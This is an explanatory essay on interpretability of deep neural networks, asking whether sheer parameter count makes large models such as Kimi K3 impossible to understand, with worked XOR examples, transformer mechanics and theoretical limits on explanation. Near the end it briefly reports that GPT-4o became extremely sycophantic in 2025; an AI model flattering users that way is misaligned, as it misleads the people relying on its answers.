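# Interpretability of deep neural networks, and whether their size rules out understanding them

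## What is inside a neural network, and why seeing it all is not understanding it

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its answers. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure adjusts these numbers over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The networks behind current chatbots contain hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. The people who train these networks can look up any of the numbers, but they mostly cannot say what method the numbers encode. Researchers disagree about whether the size of the networks makes this ignorance unavoidable.

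### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, a function that logicians call "exclusive or" (XOR). Between the inputs and the output sit two hidden neurons, A and B. A neuron, or hidden unit, is a small calculation: multiply each input by some number, add up the results, add a constant, and replace the total with zero if it is negative. One set of numbers that works is:

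A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = A − 2B

| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network has nine parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training sets. Four are the multipliers from the inputs to the hidden neurons (all 1 here), two are the multipliers from the hidden neurons to the output (1 and −2), and three are the added constants (0, −1 and 0). The values in columns A and B are activations, which the network computes again for each input, while the parameters stay the same.

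A and B make up a layer. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines a layer as a function that turns one list of numbers into another, and a network's depth as the number of layers in the chain. The XOR network has a depth of two, with A and B as the hidden layer, followed by an output layer. The university course text *Breaking Through* explains that a single layer cannot compute XOR, and that a hidden layer solves the problem by describing the inputs in new terms. A complete interpretation of this network is that A counts how many inputs are on, B responds only when both are on, and the output is A's count, minus 2 if both are on.

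Training finds the numbers by trial and correction. Suppose the multiplier from B to the output starts at −1 instead of −2. The input (1, 1) then gives 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. The loss measures how bad the outputs are. Here it is the squared error, 1² = 1. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier, which is twice the error times B's activation, or 2. The training procedure, gradient descent, moves the multiplier a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier moves by 0.1 × 2, from −1 to −1.2. The output falls to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64. If the other eight parameters stay fixed, each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and after twenty steps the multiplier is about −1.99. Real training starts from random values and adjusts all the parameters at once.

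### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models that interpretability researchers study are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which has an attention module and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions:

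h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the layer. Neither module replaces h; each adds something to it. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Because every module only adds, the vector at the end equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything that the attention modules and MLPs wrote along the way. This makes the transformer friendlier to analysis than it might have been, since a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to a given output. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step, which complicates the bookkeeping a little.)

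Attention moves information between positions, using many heads that work in parallel. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at others and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a head could put most of its weight for "it" on "cat", carrying information about the cat to the position of "it".

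The MLP handles each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of multipliers, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is a nonlinear rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero. It has the same form as the XOR network, but with thousands of inputs, neurons and outputs. A neuron in a transformer is one unit in the middle of an MLP. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron's activation as the single number σ outputs for that neuron.

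After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual loss for language models is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39.

Many of the largest models now use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the one large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token's vector to only a few of them. A very large example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, the model has 93 layers, all but one of them mixture-of-experts layers. Each of those 92 has 896 experts with 3,072 neurons apiece. The router picks 16 for each token, and two further shared experts process every token.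 Assuming that the shared experts are the same width as the others, these layers have roughly 250 million neurons, of which about 5 million process any one token. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 11,000 for each neuron.

The table below compares Kimi K3 with other recent models that have public weights. The figures come from Kimi K3's model card and the technical reports *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026).

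| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use per token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a memory module | 8 billion when reading a prompt, 16 billion when writing |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Moonshot also published the weights of a successor in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Kimi's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes it as Kimi K3 with a good deal of further training. At two bytes per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes. Anyone with enough disk space can download and read every one.

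The newest models also depart somewhat from the picture of one running vector. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a residual stream that is several vectors wide. Each layer reads a blend of these vectors, writes its output back across them, and remixes them all before the next layer. The remixing table has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one, which keeps the numbers from growing too large. Contributions from different layers still add together, but later remixing reweights what earlier layers wrote, by amounts that depend on the input. An analyst crediting an output to particular components therefore has to track more than the two-line formula shows.

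### Designing the training, not the result

The engineers who built DeepSeek-V4 chose the layout of its layers and the rule for balancing work among its experts. In the first several layers, they fixed which experts handle which token, using a formula instead of a trained router. They also chose the optimiser, the procedure that turns slopes into parameter changes, and assembled the 33 trillion tokens of text on which V4-Pro trained. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." None of these decisions specifies how the model should do a sum or recognise sarcasm.

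This division of labour is why the method is so useful. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), lists as an advantage that the designer has to find only the right general family of functions, and training finds the particular function. A designer can therefore build a system for a task without knowing how to do the task, but may still not know how once the system works.

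Even XOR shows how little the training target settles. Here is another network of the same shape:

A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = A + B

It gives the right answer in all four cases, so its loss is zero, like the earlier network's. But A responds when only x₁ is on, and B when only x₂ is on, so nothing in it counts the inputs. A training run could end at either solution, depending on the random starting values of its parameters. An observer could not tell which one it had found by testing the outputs on those four inputs, but could tell by looking at the parameters in a network with only nine of them.

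In a model with trillions of parameters, it is easy to look up any one of them but hard to understand what it does. A parameter has no meaning by itself. The −2 in the first XOR network, for example, makes sense only to someone who knows what B responds to. In a large model, a unit like B takes thousands of inputs, which are themselves unlabelled outputs of earlier layers. It is also impossible to check every input to the model. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are about 25 billion possible prompts of just two tokens.

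Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares working with these models to gardening. Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard, told the magazine that one can water a tomato plant and weed around it without having any idea how the plant works. Researchers can read all of a model's parameters and record all of its activations, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain, but the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Some findings are also confusing. Researchers may have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, then discover that they can change the model's knowledge of it by editing somewhere else.

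Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that the study of neural networks reverses the usual order of science. Physicists observe the world and look for the mathematics behind it. Researchers studying neural networks have the mathematics from the start, along with exact measurements and perfectly repeatable experiments, but they still have to experiment to learn what the mathematics does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a biologist who knew the precise reactions in every cell of a body. Such a biologist could still fail to explain why the animal was limping.

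### A short history of looking inside

Researchers were studying how networks store what they learn long before large models existed. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the simplest scheme, a local representation, in which each computing element stands for one thing. This scheme is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of its knowledge. A distributed representation has no such one-to-one match between elements and things. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that networks can learn distributed representations by themselves, so someone inspecting a trained network cannot count on finding one part for each concept.

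Systematic inspection became much more common when deep networks started to work well. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what the parts of AlexNet, an image classifier, responded to. Early layers detected edges, and deeper ones detected increasingly complex patterns. Other researchers then inspected networks that process text and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, though nobody had designed them to.

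Much of the work between 2016 and 2019 used probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover information, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Researchers found many kinds of information this way, but a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. There was a similar dispute over attention weights, which are easy to plot and tempting to read as explanations.

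*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set a more ambitious goal. It claimed that image networks consist of understandable features, such as curve detectors in early layers and detectors for floppy ears or wheels in later ones, and that the connections among them form circuits, or meaningful algorithms. This kind of work is now called mechanistic interpretability, which Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. It is similar to recovering readable source code from a finished program, except that what a network has learned was never written as source code.

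When researchers moved on to language models, they had trouble interpreting individual neurons. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, and much of the field turned to training second models to separate those features. By mid-2024 researchers were applying this method to models with billions of parameters.

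Some researchers have since returned to the view that individual neurons can be understood. In 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the early evidence, and that most neurons are readable even in models with trillions of parameters. He also co-wrote *Zoom In*, the essay that made famous the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

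## The argument that size is no excuse for ignorance

At a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky derided researchers who build statistical models of language without trying to understand what the models produce. The computer scientist Peter Norvig answered him point by point in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Norvig summarized one of Chomsky's complaints as the claim that statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight. He agreed that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time, but replied that people can still learn from the model's properties, such as where it succeeds and fails and how well it learns from more data. The essay was online by the end of May 2011, according to Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, but Norvig has revised it since, so the remark about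 billions of parameters may be newer.

An outsider could observe everything on Norvig's list without opening the model. Later writers made the bolder claim that people can also understand what goes on inside. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, but put together it has three premises:

1. To understand a system is to be able to answer questions about it from a description shorter than the system itself. Nobody has to know the value of every part.
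2. Researchers who hold a network can read every parameter and activation, change any of them, and run the network again.
3. Training leaves structure in the network that short descriptions can capture.

If these are all true, the number of parameters does not by itself make a network impossible to understand. This is a claim about what is possible in principle. People often infer from it that researchers could understand these networks with current methods, or that companies have a duty to understand what they build. Both of those claims need further support.

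### Two tables with a million entries

In a multiplication table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each entry is the row number times the column number. This one rule describes all million entries, so someone who knows it can answer questions about parts of the table they have never looked at. For example, they know that row 500 contains only multiples of 500 and that the number 7 appears exactly twice.

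A table of the same size filled with random whole numbers from 0 to 999,999 takes about 20 bits per entry to write down, or about 20 million bits (2.5 megabytes) in total. Almost certainly, no description of it is much shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than there are tables. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than the plain list. Knowing 999,999 of the entries would not help anyone predict the last one.

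Both tables have a million entries, so size cannot explain why the first one is easy. Norvig gives a smaller example. If n Supreme Court justices each shake hands with all the others, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table with ten entries, for zero to nine justices, gives the same answers. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give the new answer, 45, while the table would have no entry for it.

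A trained network is probably somewhere between the two big tables. Suppose someone overwrites 1% of the multiplication table with random numbers. The one-line rule is still right 99% of the time, but an exact description now also needs a list of 10,000 exceptions. At 20 bits for each position and 20 for each value, the list takes about 50 kilobytes. That is a fiftieth of the size of the full table, but still far more than anyone would want to memorize. Much of the disagreement about large networks is over how long the list of exceptions is and when it is safe to leave it out.

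### The models people call readable are mostly small

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that a linear model with enough inputs, a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although many people think of neural networks as opaque and older kinds of model as readable. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone can check its answer on paper when it has five inputs, but with a million the check would take about twelve days at one multiplication a second, and the person would still have little idea of what the model had learned.

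How much size matters depends on the definition of transparency, and Lipton distinguishes several. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Large networks fail this definition because of their size alone. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,300 years to produce one token.

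A looser meaning, decomposability, requires only that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Linear models seem to do well here because each weight gives the strength of one association, but a weight can change with the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immune systems. Linear models have a clear advantage only in what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model leads to a unique solution, but no such proof exists for modern deep networks.

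Lipton recommends that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability say which definition they have in mind. The argument that size is no excuse for ignorance works only if understanding a network means being able to answer questions about it from a shorter description. If understanding meant simulating every step, a large parameter count would be a sufficient excuse. People use the word in the looser sense about most complicated things. An engineer, for example, can understand a jet engine without following each molecule of air through it.

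John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He considers a textbook diagram of causes, in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret, but the mathematics doesn't use the words "season" or "rain", so the model would work in exactly the same way if random strings replaced them. Someone who had only the random strings would have to work out what each node stands for in the world, which is the same problem researchers face with an unlabelled neuron. Labels can also mislead people into thinking they have checked what a node stands for when they have only named it.

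One reviewer of Wentworth's post thought the title too strong. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the network less interpretable. But if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is readable and the comparison hardly matters. This seems right. Neural networks have no special kind of opacity, but any model gets harder to read as it grows. Replacing a large network with something readable would require a small model that does the same job, and nobody has one for tasks like general conversation.

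### What full access is worth

Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability and co-author of *Zoom In*, has often compared networks to computer programs. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he asked listeners to imagine that someone had found a program on the internet in 2012 that could do what neural networks do. Everybody, he said, would have rushed to find out how it worked. His essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) develops the comparison in detail. The binary, the version of a program that a computer runs, is a long list of machine instructions without the names and comments its programmers wrote. In Olah's comparison, a network's parameters correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor, and its activations to the contents of the computer's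 memory.

Olah responds to the objection that neural networks are too large to understand by comparing them to compiled operating systems. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions of parameters, but an operating system is also very large, and people can often understand one eventually. He writes that people often want a short explanation, when they should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program.

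The comparison has a weak point. The variables in an operating system meant something to the programmers who wrote it, but a network never had source code, as Olah acknowledges in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. So nothing guarantees that a network's activations divide into meaningful variables. In his 2022 note, Olah writes that programmers could cope with a program written as one giant function, but that trying to understand one whose memory did not break down into coherent variables "seems terrifying". His comparison therefore supports the argument only if researchers can find the variables.

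In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, replies to people who believe that good models are bound to be uninterpretable, or that faithful explanations must become uselessly complex as systems do. He writes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Understanding them ought to be much easier than understanding living things, and biologists do not seem daunted by that task. He grants that current approaches may fail, and takes this as a reason to look for better ones.

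The word "deterministic" is fair, even though chatbots give varying answers. The network computes a fixed set of probabilities for each prompt, and the variation comes mostly from a random draw afterwards, which researchers can repeat or switch off. "Designed" is true only of the architecture and the training. Potts's point about access still holds, because researchers who have a network's parameters can repeat an experiment on it exactly, which biologists cannot do with a mouse. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's model are closer to the biologist's position, or worse off.

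Sceptics mostly accept that researchers have complete access to a network but deny that this helps much. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, write that nobody they know feels they grasp how a trained network works, despite all they can inspect. Kording had earlier co-written a study in which standard neuroscience methods could not explain a microprocessor, even with full access to it. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, gives the example of three bodies moving under gravity. Newton's equations completely describe their motion, but no general formula gives their positions at a later time, so physicists have to compute the motion step by step. A complete account of the parts may therefore give no shortcut to predicting what the whole will do.

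This is true, but it does not show that access is useless. Physicists who cannot solve the general problem can still explain why the Moon stays with the Earth, and can rerun a simulation as often as they like with one mass changed. The premise is only that researchers can do experiments of this kind on a network, not that they will find anything in particular.

Another of Sarkar's objections is harder to answer. An explanation of why a model does what it does is incomplete without an explanation of how it came to be that way, which requires the training data. Companies may withhold or destroy this data, and there is too much of it for anyone to read anyway. Sarkar calculates that fifty people, spending 30 seconds on each image, would need nearly 300 days to check the labels of the 14 million images in ImageNet, a standard collection. Access to the parameters can show how a network recognises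 a face without showing which photographs it learned from. Some questions, such as whether a model is reasoning or repeating something from its training text, may require both the parameters and the training data.

### Whether there is a short description to find

Lillicrap and Kording pose the most serious challenge to the idea that training leaves structure that short descriptions can capture. They agree that understanding needs a compact description, but suspect that networks trained on complex tasks may not have one. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can be unbeatable with just three rules. Nobody knows a compact way to say how good a Go position is, and long-standing efforts to distil the game into instructional books have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that however many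 a player has learned, the rest still hold a lot of useful information. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this heavy tail of rules.

Lillicrap and Kording expect more general systems to be even harder to compress, because much of what such a system knows is a collection of separate facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. No principle would let anyone derive these facts. Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink networks. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and people found the compressed versions no easier to understand than the originals.

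There is reason to expect at least some structure in a language model, because almost every long prompt is new to it and it has to handle them all with one fixed set of parameters. A network that had stored its training text as a table of unrelated entries would have no basis for responding to a new sentence. Olah makes the same observation about ordinary software. Programmers can understand a program without checking every possible input because its code is far shorter than a list of all its inputs and outputs. A network's parameters are a finite description too, "if we can somehow understand them". This shows that the parameters greatly compress the network's behaviour, but not that a shorter or more readable description exists.

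Lillicrap and Kording also use a demanding standard. They want a description that would let programmers write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly, without training it. Such a description would have to contain everything the network has learned. But people can understand how a thing works without being able to reproduce its contents. A telephone directory has no short description, since the numbers follow no rule, yet anyone can understand how it works and use it to look up a person's number. If a language model stores facts about balloons the same way it stores facts about kites, researchers could understand the storage method and look up particular facts as needed. This would count as understanding under the definition in the argument's opening premise. Researchers have to examine real networks to find out whether they are this orderly.

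Go is a harder case than balloons, because a Go network's knowledge may not divide into separate facts. If its evaluation of a position depends on thousands of small, interacting considerations, it may be impossible to look up any one of them in isolation. The reply to Lillicrap and Kording is weakest here, and only actual explanations of such evaluations would strengthen it.

Norvig also cites the ideal gas law, P = NkT/V, which gives the pressure of a gas from its number of molecules, temperature and volume. The law leaves out the movements of individual molecules, and Norvig argues that it gives insight nobody could get by tracking them. Lillicrap and Kording answer that this works because gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth, and they expect trained networks to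 be similarly hard to summarise. They seem right that a few averages will not capture a language model. But the gas law is an extreme case, because it summarises an enormous number of molecules in a handful of quantities. A description of a network could be millions of times longer than the gas law and still be much shorter than the network.

Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether an ImageNet network can be understood. They write that it may eventually prove possible, that only some future superhuman intelligence might manage it, or that it may be impossible, in which case researchers should look for a proof. They advise concentrating on the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, which are already compact enough to fit in a few pages of code.

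Sarkar's doubt is mainly about how much people can take in. Studies of explanation have found that too much information overwhelms people, which limits how much any explanation can hold. That limit stays the same as models grow, so each explanation has to leave out more. Sarkar concludes that explanation may never catch up with the complexity of the models.

The ceiling applies to a single explanation, though, and nobody has to explain a whole model at once. No engineer has read all of an operating system, but different engineers understand different parts of it and can look up the rest. Sarkar gives examples that support this. An employee can explain being late by saying that the bus did not come, and nobody asks for a full account of the employee's brain. Engineers also model fluids very well with equations that ignore the particles. Sarkar's worry has more force for questions about a model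 as a whole. To confirm that a model *never* behaves in a certain way, someone would have to be sure that none of the detail they left out matters.

### What mathematicians have proved about explanations

Several recent papers claim to prove limits on explanation. A proof that networks above a certain number of parameters have no useful explanation would refute the argument about size. None of the papers proves this, but they do rule out some things people might have hoped for.

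Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function g that approximates f. Rao measures the complexity of each by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. K is tiny for the multiplication table and almost certainly close to 20 million bits for the random table. Rao proves that if K(g) is smaller than K(f), then g and f must disagree somewhere. If they agreed everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is a contradiction.

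The number of parameters does not appear in this theorem. That number only sets an upper limit on K(f), because one way to compute a model is to store its parameters along with a short program that runs them. Kimi K3's shortest program is therefore at most slightly longer than 5.6 terabytes. It could be nearly that long or much shorter, and no general method can determine which, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The theorem also does not specify how often a simpler rule is wrong. In the multiplication table with overwritten entries, the one-line rule is simpler than the table, so it must be wrong somewhere, and it is wrong 1% of the time. Another simpler rule might be wrong on only one input in a trillion.

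Rao has a more worrying result for Lipschitz functions, whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. For a given level of accuracy, the complexity of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This is the worst case, and not every Lipschitz function reaches it. A function that adds up a thousand inputs, for example, is Lipschitz and has a very short program. Rao also proves that local explanations, which have to be accurate only for a limited range of inputs, can be much simpler than global ones.

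Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Complete faithfulness means that a program could use the explanation to compute the probability of every output for every input, to any precision. Suzuki and Wang do not try to define interpretability, and assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short. If small terms are left out, their inequality is:

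expected log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ expected C(Y | X)

Log-perplexity measures how badly the AI predicts the correct outputs, much like the loss. C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that turns the input X into the correct output Y, and its average measures how complex the environment is. The inequality uses the same idea as file compression. A good predictor can be used to store a text in very few bits by giving the shortest codes to the most likely continuations. Anyone with the compressed text and a full description of the predictor can recover the original. If both were very short, the output would have a short program, so the environment would not be complex.

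This bound does not include the number of parameters either, and it is quite weak for ordinary conversation. A program can always print an answer word for word, so C(Y | X) is never much larger than the answer itself. An answer of 1,000 tokens from Kimi K3's vocabulary takes at most about 17,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes. For answers of that length, the inequality rules out only complete explanations shorter than about a page, and nobody hopes to explain a chatbot that briefly. The bound can be higher for longer outputs, such as images or a long series of conversations treated as a single output.

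Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop aiming for complete faithfulness and should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use. They want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. People who say that size is no excuse can accept all this, since they never asked for a perfect copy of the model in a shorter form. The results do matter to anyone who wants a guarantee, because an explanation that is right 99.9% of the time may still miss the rare behaviour a safety inspector was looking for, and neither theorem shows that what it misses is harmless.

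*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines a particular weakness of current methods, but despite its title, it does not prove that interpretability is impossible. Researchers often interpret a second network that imitates part of the model, because the second network is easier to read. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and a transcoder imitates an MLP in a similar way. If the imitation is inaccurate, what researchers learn from it may not be true of the model.

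Ladner and Althoff tested five models by replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym, looking for cases where this changed the interpretation. They compared the 20 most active features before and after, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. An overlap of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0.27 means they share eight or nine of the 20 features. The table gives the overlap in each model's worst layer.

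| Model | Parameters | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1.8 billion | 0.37 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 0.62 | 0.46 |

With sparse autoencoders, the largest model had the most stable features and the smallest had the least stable. With transcoders, it was the other way round. The five models differ in much besides size, so they cannot establish a trend, and all are tiny next to Kimi K3. But these results do not suggest that interpretations become unstable just because a model is bigger. Some of the instability also comes from the models themselves. Ladner and Althoff found that the same small changes altered the underlying model's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

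The paper's proven result is more encouraging than its title. It gives a method for computing a guaranteed upper limit on how far a stand-in can depart from one layer of the model, for every input within a small region around a given one. The computing time grows with the number of features in the stand-in multiplied by the square of the residual stream's width. Doubling both makes the check take eight times as long, so size slows it considerably but manageably. On a laptop, the check took a median of 1.4 minutes for each layer and sentence. Training a stand-in for GPT-2 with this check in mind lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%. The method does not yet work for a whole model at once, and even after the new training it could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

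They also cite a 2017 proof that does concern size. Guy Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard to verify properties of a neural network exactly, such as whether any input in a certain region leads to a forbidden output. In the worst cases, the running time of every known method becomes impractical as networks grow. Practical tools instead compute bounds on the network's output that are always correct but sometimes too loose to settle the question. So some questions about large networks may be impossible to answer exactly in a reasonable time, even with every parameter available. The proof does not show which networks are the worst cases, and it concerns certainty about a whole region of inputs, which is more than people usually mean by understanding.

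### Possible, feasible and obligatory

None of these results shows that a large network is beyond understanding in principle. Whether people can understand one with current methods is a separate question, and the early numbers were not good. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The models were thus several million times larger. He called the worry about scale very reasonable and "the main downside of circuits".

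In 2021, Olah was optimistic that networks could be understood despite their size. Patterns recur, and one recurring pattern can simplify a network by a factor of ten or more. For example, an image network may have many neurons that detect the same shape at different angles, and one explanation then covers them all. Larger models may also be easier to understand in some ways. Researchers might find larger structures, which Olah compares to tissues in a body, and work at that level. If the stakes were high enough, society could also pay for a great deal of human labour to audit a network. Only this last option is sure to be available, because the others depend on what networks turn out to be like.

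The word "excuse" raises the further question of whether the people who build these systems ought to understand them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls working out how models think and operate "a task of overriding importance", and says that for decades the conventional wisdom was that it could not be done. If that were right, nobody could blame the builders for their ignorance, since people have no duty to do the impossible. The argument about size removes that defence, but builders could still argue, for example, that the work costs too much, or that spending the money on something else would make AI safer.

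Sarkar argues that explanations take scientists' and programmers' time, and computing power each time someone asks for one. Most uses of technology are mundane, and people who use recommendation systems and search suggestions every day rarely want an explanation. A model can be useful long before anyone can explain it. But Sarkar also notes that larger models tend to be more general, so the same model may work in both low-risk and high-risk roles. A company that sells one model for both writing birthday messages and advising doctors cannot easily decide how well it needs to understand the model from the low-risk use alone.

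Potts, who would like interpretability to succeed, gives a more practical answer. He admits that it has not come close to making AI safer so far. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used its circuits or activations to find the cause. If his livelihood and reputation depended on judging the risk of a particular model, Potts says he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest serious money in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to eventually stop being enough.

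## What counts as understanding a network

Understanding a network depends on what people can do with a description of it, so a short description is not always enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original file but does not obviously help anyone understand it. Crook and Kästner write in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that someone grasps a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer many kinds of questions about it, and control it or at least describe how to. Each of these abilities comes in degrees, so people can understand a network in part.

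### Five senses of understanding

The table lists five things researchers may mean when they say they understand a network, from weakest to strongest. The examples use the small XOR network whose output is A − 2B.

| What a researcher can do | Example in the XOR network | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what a part responds to | B is active only when both inputs are on | The part's activations on varied inputs, including ones chosen to break the description |
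| Predict behaviour on new inputs | The input (1, 1) will give 0 | Correct predictions made before running the network |
| Predict the effect of a change | With B switched off, (1, 1) will give 2 | Experiments that make the change |
| Rebuild the mechanism by hand | "Count the inputs that are on, and subtract 2 if both are" | Handwritten parts that work in place of the learned ones |
| Prove a bound on behaviour | The network is right on every input | A proof much shorter than a check of every input |

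The order is only rough. Regular users of a chatbot can often predict its answers without knowing anything about its parts. Anyone can also predict a network's outputs perfectly by running it, or prove how accurate it is by trying every input, if there are few enough. Neither requires understanding, so prediction and proof are evidence of understanding only when the explanation lets someone do them with less computation than these methods take.

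Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, distinguish two goals that people often confuse. Semantic interpretation aims to identify what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation aims to identify the operations it performs on those representations. A researcher could correctly label every neuron in a network and still not know how the network computes one representation from another.

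### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Many explanations identify a circuit, a small set of components said to do a particular job. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced three tests for such claims, using a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. After text like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should favour "Mary" over "John". The score F measures how strongly it does so on average.

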